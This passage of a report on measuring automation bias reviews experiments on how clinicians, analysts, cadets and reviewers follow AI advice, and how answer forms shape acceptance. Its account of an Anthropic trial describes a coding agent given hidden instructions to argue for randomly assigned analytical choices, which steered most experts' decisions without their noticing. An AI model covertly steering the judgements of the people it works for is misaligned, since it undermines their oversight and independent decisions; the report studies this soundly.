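With the tool, the clinician finds ten more tumours and raises 14 more false alarms. Sensitivity, here the ability to tell cases with tumours from cases without, has barely changed. The clinician has become more willing to say yes, and could have achieved the same result without the tool by being less strict.

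Whether the lower threshold is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If both kinds are equally serious and half the scans have tumours, the best threshold is 0, and the lower threshold reduces overall accuracy from 80% to 78%. If a missed tumour is twice as serious as a false alarm, the best threshold is about −0.41, which is almost exactly where the tool has moved the clinician's threshold.

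The same theory can show how much deference to expect from a sensible user. Suppose a tool flags 90% of scans with tumours and 10% of healthy ones, so that a flag favours a tumour by 9 to 1. Assume again that half the scans have tumours and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, and also that the tool's errors are unrelated to the clinician's. A clinician with a sensitivity of 1.68 should then use two thresholds:

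flagged scans: c = −ln(9) ÷ 1.68 ≈ −1.3

unflagged scans: c = +ln(9) ÷ 1.68 ≈ +1.3

This clinician would be right on about 92% of scans, compared with 80% for the clinician alone and 90% for the tool alone. But they would also accept about 68% of the tool's false flags, because on most of those scans the visible evidence is too weak to outweigh a flag that is usually right. A high rate of over-reliance therefore doesn't prove that the user weighs advice badly. Calculating c separately for flagged and unflagged scans gives better evidence. The user is giving the tool too much weight if the two thresholds are further apart than the tool's accuracy justifies, and too little if they are closer together.

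### Judging human oversight by the same measures

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection to judge the people who oversee automated decisions. Laws and guidelines often require "effective" oversight without specifying how to check for it. Langer and colleagues break it down into reliably detecting errors and effectively intervening. The signal is a faulty output, either inaccurate or unfair. A hit is a faulty output that the overseer challenges, and a false alarm is a challenge to a sound one. Over-reliance appears as a low hit rate and under-reliance as a high false alarm rate.

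These rates distinguish the two clinicians in the earlier example, where the tool gave 90 right verdicts and 10 wrong ones. For the clinician who rejects a tenth of the verdicts at random, both rates are 0.10, so d' is 0. The clinician who rejects six wrong verdicts and two right ones has a hit rate of 0.60 and a false alarm rate of 0.02, so d' is about 2.3.

Measuring sensitivity and threshold separately helps a designer choose a remedy. A general warning that the tool makes mistakes may lead users to challenge more of its advice, whether right or wrong, which lowers the threshold but leaves d' unchanged. To raise d', the designer has to give users better evidence or teach them to read it.

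In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found a display that moved users in the other direction. Their 240 participants judged used-car prices with an AI that combined a photo-based and a specification-based assessment. Some saw both assessments as well as the combined advice. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so it was no more likely to be right when they did. Participants who could see the agreement still followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, they needed more evidence before challenging the tool and were no better at spotting its mistakes. Because the tool was usually right, following it more often can raise overall accuracy, so Mishra and colleagues argue that researchers cannot diagnose reliance from accuracy alone.

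An overseer may have a low d' through no fault of their own. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats monitoring as a signal detection task, lists the overseer's ability to detect the relevant cues as a precondition. A loan officer who sees only a score has no such cues. Unfairness is especially hard to see in single outputs, because a refusal may look reasonable until the officer compares it with decisions on similar applicants. The tester must also decide in advance which outputs count as unfair, and people may disagree about that.

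Rare errors can make d' hard to calculate. An overseer who accepts all 100 verdicts has a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 0, and Z(0) is minus infinity. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each number of cases. With 10 wrong and 90 right verdicts, an overseer who challenged nothing then gets a d' of about 0.85, only because there are more right verdicts than wrong ones. Pooling the answers of many users before calculating the rates reduces the problem, and publishing the raw counts lets others see it.

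### Randomising which defensible option the tool favours

Both methods so far depend on knowing which answers are right. When two options are equally defensible, a tester can instead flip a coin to decide which one the tool favours. If the tool has no influence, people will choose option A about equally often either way. The measure is a simple difference:

influence = share choosing A when the tool favours A − share choosing A when it favours B

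Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, used this design in a trial at the AI company Anthropic, which published the results in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the researchers wanted to know whether experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, as people usually assume.

Fifty analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. All had experience of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect a programme had. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to roll the service out to all farms or discontinue it, and had set a threshold of a 3% to 4% gain in productivity. It had not defined productivity. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions that each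 analyst faced:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | yield per unit of operating cost | crop yield per hectare |
| Comparison method | compare levels, with statistical adjustment | compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Farms covered | all members | enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | by production | every farm equally |
| Recommendation | discontinue | roll out |

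A separate coin flip for each decision determined which side the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the instructions, and none guessed.

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The formula above gives an influence of 72 percentage points (p < 0.001). If nobody reacted against the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of the decisions, and half of the other 28% matched it by chance.

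When the agent argued against a side an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60% of the time. The agent's estimated effect on switching was 53 percentage points, which implies that only about 7% switched when the agent agreed with them. Few of the switches were therefore spontaneous changes of mind. But most of the agent's influence came before analysts had taken a side. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its side first on 77% of the decisions, and that on 39% of them the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

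The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069), but the trial of 50 people was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly, because each analytical choice could move the estimated gain by several points, enough to cross the board's threshold. In an unplanned analysis, the sides assigned on the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A reviewer who checked only whether the recommendation followed from the analysis would miss this influence.

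When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

#### What limits the trial

Strictly speaking, the trial did not measure automation bias. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the analysts had no contrary evidence to ignore. Some may have had no preference and accepted the agent's option to save time, which would be sensible if the choice made no difference. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded by the agent or just went along with it.

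The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the results. An effect of 72 points is too large to result from a convenient choice of analysis, so the late registration matters more for borderline results such as the one on recommendations.

The study used only one task, with synthetic data, and the analysts were new to farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, but a sample of 50 is small for comparing subgroups.

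The agent was also instructed to take a side, and without that instruction it might argue less firmly. It still would not be neutral, because when the researchers ran it repeatedly with no assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. In ordinary use, it would therefore push analysts in the same direction, and separate teams might mistake their matching conclusions for independent confirmation.

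The trial also found signs of a large benefit. About six of the 11 analyses done without the agent (55%) had severe flaws in method or code, compared with three of the 50 done with it (6%). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. But only 11 people worked without the agent, and they chose to do so, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), so the two groups may have differed in skill from the start. The figures are still a reason not to treat the 86% as a case for removing the agent. An organisation could keep the help with code and ask analysts to write down their own preference on each judgement call first.

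#### Comparing the tool with an equally good source

Researchers can also measure deference without a right answer by comparing responses to the tool with responses to a source of equally strong evidence. DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) describes an experiment in which 372 Danish general practitioners assessed the risk of a urinary tract infection. An AI diagnosis persuaded them less than an equivalent rapid test did. Doctors who cared only about the strength of the evidence would have responded equally to both. The gap does not show which response was mistaken, because the doctors may have undervalued the AI or overvalued the familiar test. But it helps balance the Anthropic trial by showing that professionals can give a tool less weight than a comparable source.

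### Recording what users opened, looked at and spent time on

None of these designs shows how a user came to follow the advice. A record of the user's behaviour during the task can help show this, particularly whether users who accepted wrong advice had looked at the evidence against it.

The easiest record to collect is a log of what information users open. Suppose a tool shows its verdict immediately but keeps the laboratory results behind a click. If users accepted 40 wrong verdicts and opened the results in only ten of those cases, most of the failures came from not looking, so the designer should put the results where users will see them. If they opened the results in 35 of the 40, making them easier to see will help little. The tester should also log how often people open the results when they have no advice. A fall from 90% without advice to 50% with it would show that the tool is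 replacing users' own checking. Testers should not move evidence behind a click just to measure whether users open it, because the extra step may discourage checking.

Time is even easier to record but harder to interpret. A user who accepts a long report in two seconds probably did not read it, but one who accepts advice that quickly on a simple case may be an expert. Comparing each user's times on similar cases with and without advice removes some of the differences between people. A user who takes longer may have been reading the tool's explanation rather than checking the evidence.

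Eye tracking can measure checking when everything is visible at once and there are no clicks to log, as with a row of cockpit gauges. It can show whether a pilot looked at the engine temperature between a fire warning and the decision to shut the engine down. But the pilot may have looked without taking in the reading, so gaze is better evidence that someone failed to check than that they checked properly.

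The transcript of a conversation with a tool also records the user's process, as in the Anthropic researchers' figures on who took a side first and how often analysts asked about alternatives. Researchers can also ask users to think aloud. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals did so while completing a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more to the agent got further through the test, but their solutions were invalid more often. Experts tended to break the task into parts and check the agent's output, and finished less as a result. The participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts may have delegated more. Thinking aloud may also make people more careful than they would be in silence.

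Process records are most useful when combined with randomised advice. On their own they cannot show that the advice influenced the answer, since a user who opened nothing may have reached the same answer from earlier knowledge of the case.

### Why users' own accounts are not enough

People are poor judges of what influenced them, so asking users how far they relied on the tool is unreliable, although it would be much cheaper. The Transmitter describes a study in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the valuations of agents, who averaged seven to nine years of experience, as much as those of undergraduates. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgement.

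The analysts in the Anthropic trial recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they were not simply forgetful. But 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and those who had followed every assigned side were as confident as the rest. One explanation is that people feel an argument is their own once they understand and accept it. However, more analysts may have been aware of the agent's role than the 15% who mentioned it, because people asked to justify a method give reasons for it and may not think to say where those reasons came from. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

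Helpfulness ratings are no better. In the experiment with steering advisers, 79% to 87% of participants called those advisers helpful on financial decisions, although the advisers were pushing them towards worse options. The figure for the neutral adviser was 97.5%, so participants noticed some difference, but a manager who saw only the steering advisers' ratings would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

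Questionnaires are still the natural way to find out what users believe, such as how often they think the tool is wrong. Questions that test knowledge can reveal more than questions that ask for a self-assessment. For example, an analyst who cannot give the best argument for the rejected option probably never considered it seriously, even if the choice felt independent.

### Matching the method to the question

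| Method | Question it answers | Needs a first answer? | Needs a known right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers before and after advice | Which answers did users change after seeing the advice, and for better or worse? | Yes | Yes, to judge whether a change was for the better |
| Random assignment to no, right or wrong advice | How many errors does the advice cause, and how many does it prevent? | No | Yes |
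| Signal detection | Can users tell cases apart better, or are they only readier to say yes? | No | Yes |
| Random choice of the favoured option | How often does the tool settle a judgement call? | No | No |
| Comparison with an equally informative source | Do users give the tool's evidence the same weight as other evidence? | No | No, but the two sources must be equally accurate |
| Logs, timing, gaze and thinking aloud | Did users look at the evidence before accepting the advice? | No | No |
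| Questionnaires | What do users believe about the tool and their own reliance on it? | No | No |

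## How often users follow wrong advice

Published results give testers only a rough idea of whether the rate at which their users follow wrong advice is unusual. The results range from users following wrong advice in 4% of trials to users giving wrong answers in 80% of the cases where the advice was wrong. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted and what they compared it with.

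### Radiologists and a simulated tool

One of the largest effects comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast-imaging findings. With each image, the radiologists saw a category that they wrongly believed an AI had suggested. The suggestion was right for all of the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

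| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by the Radiological Society of North America. The least and most experienced readers differed in accuracy by less than three percentage points when the suggestions were right, and by 26 points when they were wrong. A hospital that tested a tool only on cases the tool got right would see almost no difference between its novices and experts.

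The experiment compared right advice with wrong advice and had no unaided condition, so the fall from 80% to 20% does not measure the harm from wrong advice alone. If the inexperienced readers would have rated 50% of the images correctly without advice, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 30 points and right suggestions raised it by 30. If they would have rated 70% correctly, the drop was 50 points and the rise was 10. BI-RADS also has several categories, so a reader could reject the suggestion and still choose a wrong rating.

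The researchers made up the suggestions, so the errors in them may have been easier or harder to spot than those of a real product. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. Frequent errors could have made readers check more carefully, while knowing that no patient was at risk could have made them check less.

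The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave readers a reason to trust the system before it first failed. Their experience was more like using a tool with a long good record than one that makes mistakes in its first week. No group started with a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, so we can't tell how much the opening run affected the results. The effect may have been small, because *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes an experiment in which the order of right and wrong suggestions did not change how readily physicians accepted later ones.

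Other studies include the missing unaided baseline. Sánchez describes one in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Failing to detect these cancers is an omission error, and the 32-point difference is a direct estimate of how much detection fell when the AI failed to flag a cancer. However, the study had few readers and deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. In a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice made a correct decision far more likely, and wrong advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

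Rates from everyday care are scarcer. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of software that reads electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted the software's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, recruited only physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The course covered what the models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

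In mid-2025, 44 of these physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, specifies errors that a trained doctor should be able to identify, so the cases should have contained evidence contradicting the wrong recommendations, which a test of automation bias needs.

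Three assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with sound recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

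These averages appear to cover all six cases, and both groups received sound advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted loss on the cases with flawed advice was about 28 points, twice the published figure.

No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether a tool that is wrong half the time is worse than no tool. It also had no untrained group, as Sánchez points out, so we know that the course did not prevent the harm but not whether it reduced it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again planted errors in three of six cases, this time with ChatGPT-5.1. Warning cues raised the scores of AI-trained physicians by 7.6 points, so training had evidently left room for improvement.

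### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had ten seconds or less to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. About half the recommendations were wrong.

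In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Judging by the numbers of trials (516 and 1,592), these percentages seem to include rounds with right advice, where nobody could make this mistake. Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression on the wrong-advice rounds alone, which gives higher rates. Even these rates seem to include people whose first answer already matched the wrong advice. Practice scores allow a rough correction, if people's first answers were as accurate in the main rounds as in practice.

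| Rounds counted | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Those with wrong advice (regression estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Those with wrong advice and a right first answer (rough estimate) | 11% | 35% |

The cadets did better on every count, but the comparison cannot show that their education was the reason. Nobody assigned people to West Point at random, and the groups differed in many other ways. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become far more familiar. The cadets also got 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to stand by a first answer. More of the cadets studied science or engineering (59% against 36%), fewer were women (28% against 57%), and all attended one American institution.

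The gap remained after the regression adjusted for practice accuracy, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. The regression did not adjust for country or year, and no survey question captures everything that leads someone to apply to a military academy and get in. AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that the cadets' AI teaching protected them. However, 870 trials may be too few to detect a modest effect. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference.

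The cadets switched more often when the tool was described as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the public (11.7% and 11.4%). Because it was unrelated to the tool's accuracy in this experiment, the cadets' response shows how far a supplier's unsupported assurance could influence careful users, although it is sensible to give more weight to a better-tested tool outside the laboratory.

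Kahn and colleagues report under-reliance, meaning the rejection of correct advice, in 44.4% of trials for the cadets and 45.1% for the public. Only about half the trials had correct advice, so taken literally, these figures mean that participants rejected correct advice nearly every time they received it. The figures probably include people who were already right and had nothing to change, so the study is weak evidence on whether the cadets' caution led them to reject good advice.

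### When an algorithm gets no special deference

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that participants did not generally follow an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher, and attributed it either to an algorithm or to a human expert. A second study gave the same result.

The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. In a third study, with civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc again found no greater deference to the algorithm than to the expert, but they did not find the stereotype effect.

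These results contradict the claim that people trust machines more than experts. They do not show that people resist wrong advice, because participants who followed both advisers too readily would produce the same lack of difference. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. If people rely too much on advice in general, correcting their beliefs about AI will not solve the problem. In the trust game described earlier, however, only the AI label swayed players, which suggests that the label matters in some settings.

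An average can also hide selective following. Suppose managers accept 60% of a tool's wrong low ratings for minority teachers and 40% for other teachers. If the two groups are equally common in the test, the overall rate is 50%, which doesn't show the difference. A tester can look for it by showing different users the same file and wrong rating, changing only the teacher's background. The difference matters most when the tool also underrates minority teachers, because managers are then more likely to accept its errors for the group it gets wrong more often.

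People also fail to benefit from good advice. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex cases with conventional resources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little from using it. Some may have written poor prompts, and others may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. If dismissal was the main cause, making every user more sceptical in response to the mammography results would make this problem worse.

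### What may reconcile the findings

The studies differ in task, users and measures all at once, so any explanation for their different results is a hypothesis. Four factors seem likely to matter.

The difficulty of checking the advice fits the pattern best. Participants in the teacher studies had the contrary evidence in front of them. So did participants in Skitka's written scenario, where the preference for the computer also disappeared. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare the wings and tail with a guide. A radiologist who doubts a suggested BI-RADS category has no such guide and must make a fine judgement, which a novice may not yet be able to do. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that users defer more as advice becomes harder to check.

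Expertise in the task helps users resist wrong advice, while knowledge of AI has a less consistent effect. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave correct ratings more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, though only five very experienced radiologists took part. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the aircraft task with 9,000 adults in the survey that also supplied the West Point study's public sample. People with the least AI background were slightly averse to the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among those with a little background and levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners who know just enough to think they understand a subject. The survey compared different people at one time, so it does not show how a person changes as they learn more, but it raises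 the possibility that a short introductory course could make wary users over-reliant.

Self-confidence makes people keep their own answers, which protects them only when those answers are right. Horowitz and Kahn cite research by Chong and colleagues in which people with low self-confidence relied more on AI, while very confident people could reject its advice unfairly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed suggested labels for data. Those with more favourable attitudes to AI were less likely to correct wrong suggestions marked as coming from AI.

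Evidence on time pressure is mixed. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) cites reviews that found automation bias more common in hurried decisions. But a countdown did not make wrong switches more frequent in the pathology study, and the physicians in Pakistan made errors even with more than 12 minutes for each case. Time probably matters most when checking is possible but slow. It matters little to users who can check an answer in seconds or who lack the knowledge to check it at all.

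Before using any published rate as a baseline, a tester should record how long a proper check takes, how well users do the task alone and how confident they are. A rate measured with novices under time pressure is a poor predictor of how often specialists will follow wrong advice when they have the evidence in front of them.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The main experiments in this section show why averaging the published rates does not give a normal level of automation bias.

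| Participants | Share of advice that was wrong | Compared with | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 radiologists | 12 of the last 40 suggestions | the same readers after right suggestions | correct ratings: 20–46% against 80–82% |
| 10 breast-screening readers | deliberately high | the same readers without AI | cancers found among those the AI missed: 39% against 71% |
| 44 AI-trained physicians | 3 of 6 cases, in one group | physicians with sound recommendations | reasoning score: 73% against 85% |
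| 236 cadets | about half | 702 members of the public | switches to wrong AI advice, in wrong-advice rounds: 8% against 18% |

Averaging these results would not give a meaningful figure, because wrong ratings, missed cancers, lost points for reasoning and changed answers are different outcomes. The studies also make different comparisons. The breast-screening study estimates how much worse participants did with the AI than when working alone, while the physician trial estimates how much worse they did with flawed advice than with sound advice. The second difference is usually larger because sound advice improves performance.

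The rate reported for the same behaviour also depends on the denominator, which is why the cadets' rate can be given as 4%, 8% or 11%. A tool reported with the 11% kind of rate would look almost three times as dangerous as one reported with the 4% kind, even if users behaved identically with both.

Other published percentages do not measure how often users accept errors. In the Anthropic trial, 86% of decisions matched the agent's side when both sides were defensible. The share of AI-drafted messages that users send with an error still in them depends partly on how many errors each draft contained.

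Pooling makes sense only for studies that use the same outcome, denominator and comparison, and test similar people on similar tasks. For a particular tool, it is better to measure a new baseline with the people who will use it. Published rates can still help with planning. If users in similar studies accepted 20% to 50% of wrong advice, the tester can include enough cases to measure any rate in that range.

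### What a more accurate tool changes

A better tool gives wrong advice less often, so fewer errors get through even if users are no better at noticing them, as in the earlier example of the 100 scans. The two factors multiply:

accepted errors = number of wrong recommendations × share of them that users accept

If users follow the same share of wrong advice as before, their checks give no more protection to a patient whose scan the tool misreads. The share may even rise. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. We would expect this if people stop checking because they seldom find errors.

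| Tool | Wrong recommendations per 100 cases | Share accepted | Accepted errors per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Much better, users as vigilant as before | 1 | 40% | 0.4 |
| Much better, users less vigilant | 1 | 70% | 0.7 |
| Somewhat better, users much less vigilant | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |

In the third row, users catch 30% of the errors instead of the 60% they caught with the original tool, yet far fewer errors get through. In the last row, the loss of vigilance outweighs the improvement in the tool. The numbers are invented, but they show why a designer needs both factors. A fall in accepted errors can hide a decline in checking, and a high acceptance rate does not by itself mean that a tool does more harm than good.

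Large trials of working tools measure the combined effect of correct and wrong advice. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI-supported mammogram reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared. This is strong evidence of a benefit. It is compatible with the finding that readers miss more of the cancers an AI fails to flag, because the extra cancers found can outnumber the extra ones missed.

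An organisation that relies on human review to catch a tool's rare errors needs to measure directly how often reviewers catch them. Routine records may contain too few errors for this. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, 1,000 cases will include only about ten errors for reviewers to catch.

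## Answer forms and pre-filled drafts that favour acceptance

If reviewers rarely catch a tool's errors, the form they fill in may be part of the cause. Suppose a loan officer's screen shows the scoring system's rating, "high risk", with "Accept" already selected, so that one click files the rating. To disagree, the officer must select "Reject", choose another rating, type an explanation and rewrite the refusal letter that the software has drafted. The form has no "cannot tell" option, so an officer with no opinion will probably accept the rating.

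Most of these features make agreeing less work than disagreeing. To see how that changes a decision, let p be the officer's estimate of the chance that the rating is wrong. Suppose the officer considers accepting a wrong rating and rejecting a right one equally bad, and counts either mistake as a cost of 1. Let k be the extra effort of rejecting, on the same scale. Rejecting is then worthwhile only if:

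p − (1 − p) > k, which means p > (1 + k) ÷ 2

If both answers take the same effort, k is 0 and the officer should reject any rating that is more likely wrong than right. If the extra fields are a fifth as unwelcome as a mistake, the officer should be at least 60% sure that a rating is wrong before rejecting it. In signal detection terms, the extra fields raise the evidence threshold for rejecting a rating. We expect the officer to catch fewer wrong ratings and overturn fewer right ones.

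Two of the features also make the record misleading. With "Accept" pre-selected, an officer who studied the file and agreed leaves the same record as one who clicked without reading. Without a "cannot tell" option, an officer who can judge only 70 files out of 100 may accept the tool's rating on the other 30. Accepting may well be the best guess for those files, but the bank will believe that a person has checked all 100 ratings.

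### Extra work after rejecting a suggestion

Survey researchers have long known that people who notice which answers bring follow-up questions start to avoid those answers. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether reviewers of AI suggestions do the same. Their 2,784 participants, US residents recruited online, checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. (The finding on attitudes to AI quoted earlier from the *International AI Safety Report* comes from this experiment.)

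Each participant saw ten tables, each with a suggested value and a question above it, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" Scope 3 emissions are indirect emissions along a company's value chain. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that a language model had made on the same material.

The experiment varied three things independently, which gave eight versions of the task. In half the versions, participants who answered "Incorrect" also had to enter the correct value. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all incorrect. Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

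The researchers scored only the last seven tables, which had four wrong suggestions and three right ones, using these measures:

undercorrection = wrong suggestions marked correct ÷ all wrong suggestions

overcorrection = right suggestions marked incorrect ÷ all right suggestions

accuracy = suggestions marked as they should be ÷ all suggestions

The extra field made a clear difference to the measures, but the bonus and the first three suggestions did not. Participants who had to enter a correct value made fewer corrections. They missed more of the wrong suggestions (undercorrection, a measure of over-reliance) and overturned fewer of the right ones (overcorrection, a measure of under-reliance).

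### Why fewer corrections did not lower accuracy

Raw accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement (68%) than without it (66%, p = 0.028), but the paper's abstract omits this. According to the abstract, the requirement "reduced human engagement" and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions, so a reader would assume that it did harm.

Both statements can be true because accuracy also counts the right suggestions that people leave alone. Beck and colleagues show the rates of undercorrection and overcorrection in a chart, but invented rates are enough to explain the pattern. Suppose the requirement raised undercorrection from 30% to 34% and lowered overcorrection from 40% to 30%:

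without the requirement: (4 × 0.70 + 3 × 0.60) ÷ 7 = 66%

with the requirement: (4 × 0.66 + 3 × 0.70) ÷ 7 = 68%

The balance depends on how often the tool is wrong. More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, far more than anyone would tolerate in a working tool. If people behaved the same way with tools of different quality, the invented rates would give these results:

| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Accuracy without the requirement | Accuracy with it |
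|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61% | 70% |
| 57%, as in the experiment | 66% | 68% |
| 90% | 69% | 66% |

If a tool is wrong 5% of the time, 50 of every 1,000 suggestions would be wrong. Users would accept 17 of those with the requirement and 15 without it, but they would also reject 95 fewer correct suggestions. The requirement would do harm overall only if a missed error was at least about 48 times as serious as a wrongful rejection. A missed error might be that serious in a cancer clinic, but probably not in a database of company emissions.

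The evidence for a benefit is weak too. In a regression controlling for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent, Beck and colleagues still found that the extra field led people to make fewer corrections and overturn fewer correct suggestions, but they found no change in accuracy. A designer can conclude that the extra field changes which mistakes people make, but not that it makes them better or worse reviewers.

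People who must supply the correct value have to look for it in the table, and may find that the suggestion was right. This extra care would reduce overcorrection, so fewer corrections do not necessarily mean less engagement. Saving effort is still a simpler explanation for the rise in undercorrection, and both may have happened at once.

Accuracy counts only the choice between "Correct" and "Incorrect", so a participant who rejected a wrong figure and entered another wrong figure still scored a point. The score also does not reflect that the form without the extra field collects no replacement value, which someone else then has to find. Beck and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that the first group would have no reason to avoid "Incorrect".

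A better form would also have done little for the hardest errors. Participants caught 82% of the misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or scope, but only 31% of those that broke a rule for what counts as a valid figure, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. On one table, the suggestion was right but recognising this took specialist knowledge of emissions accounting, and only 21% of participants marked it correctly. The experiment had no group working without suggestions.

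### Drafts that the user only has to send

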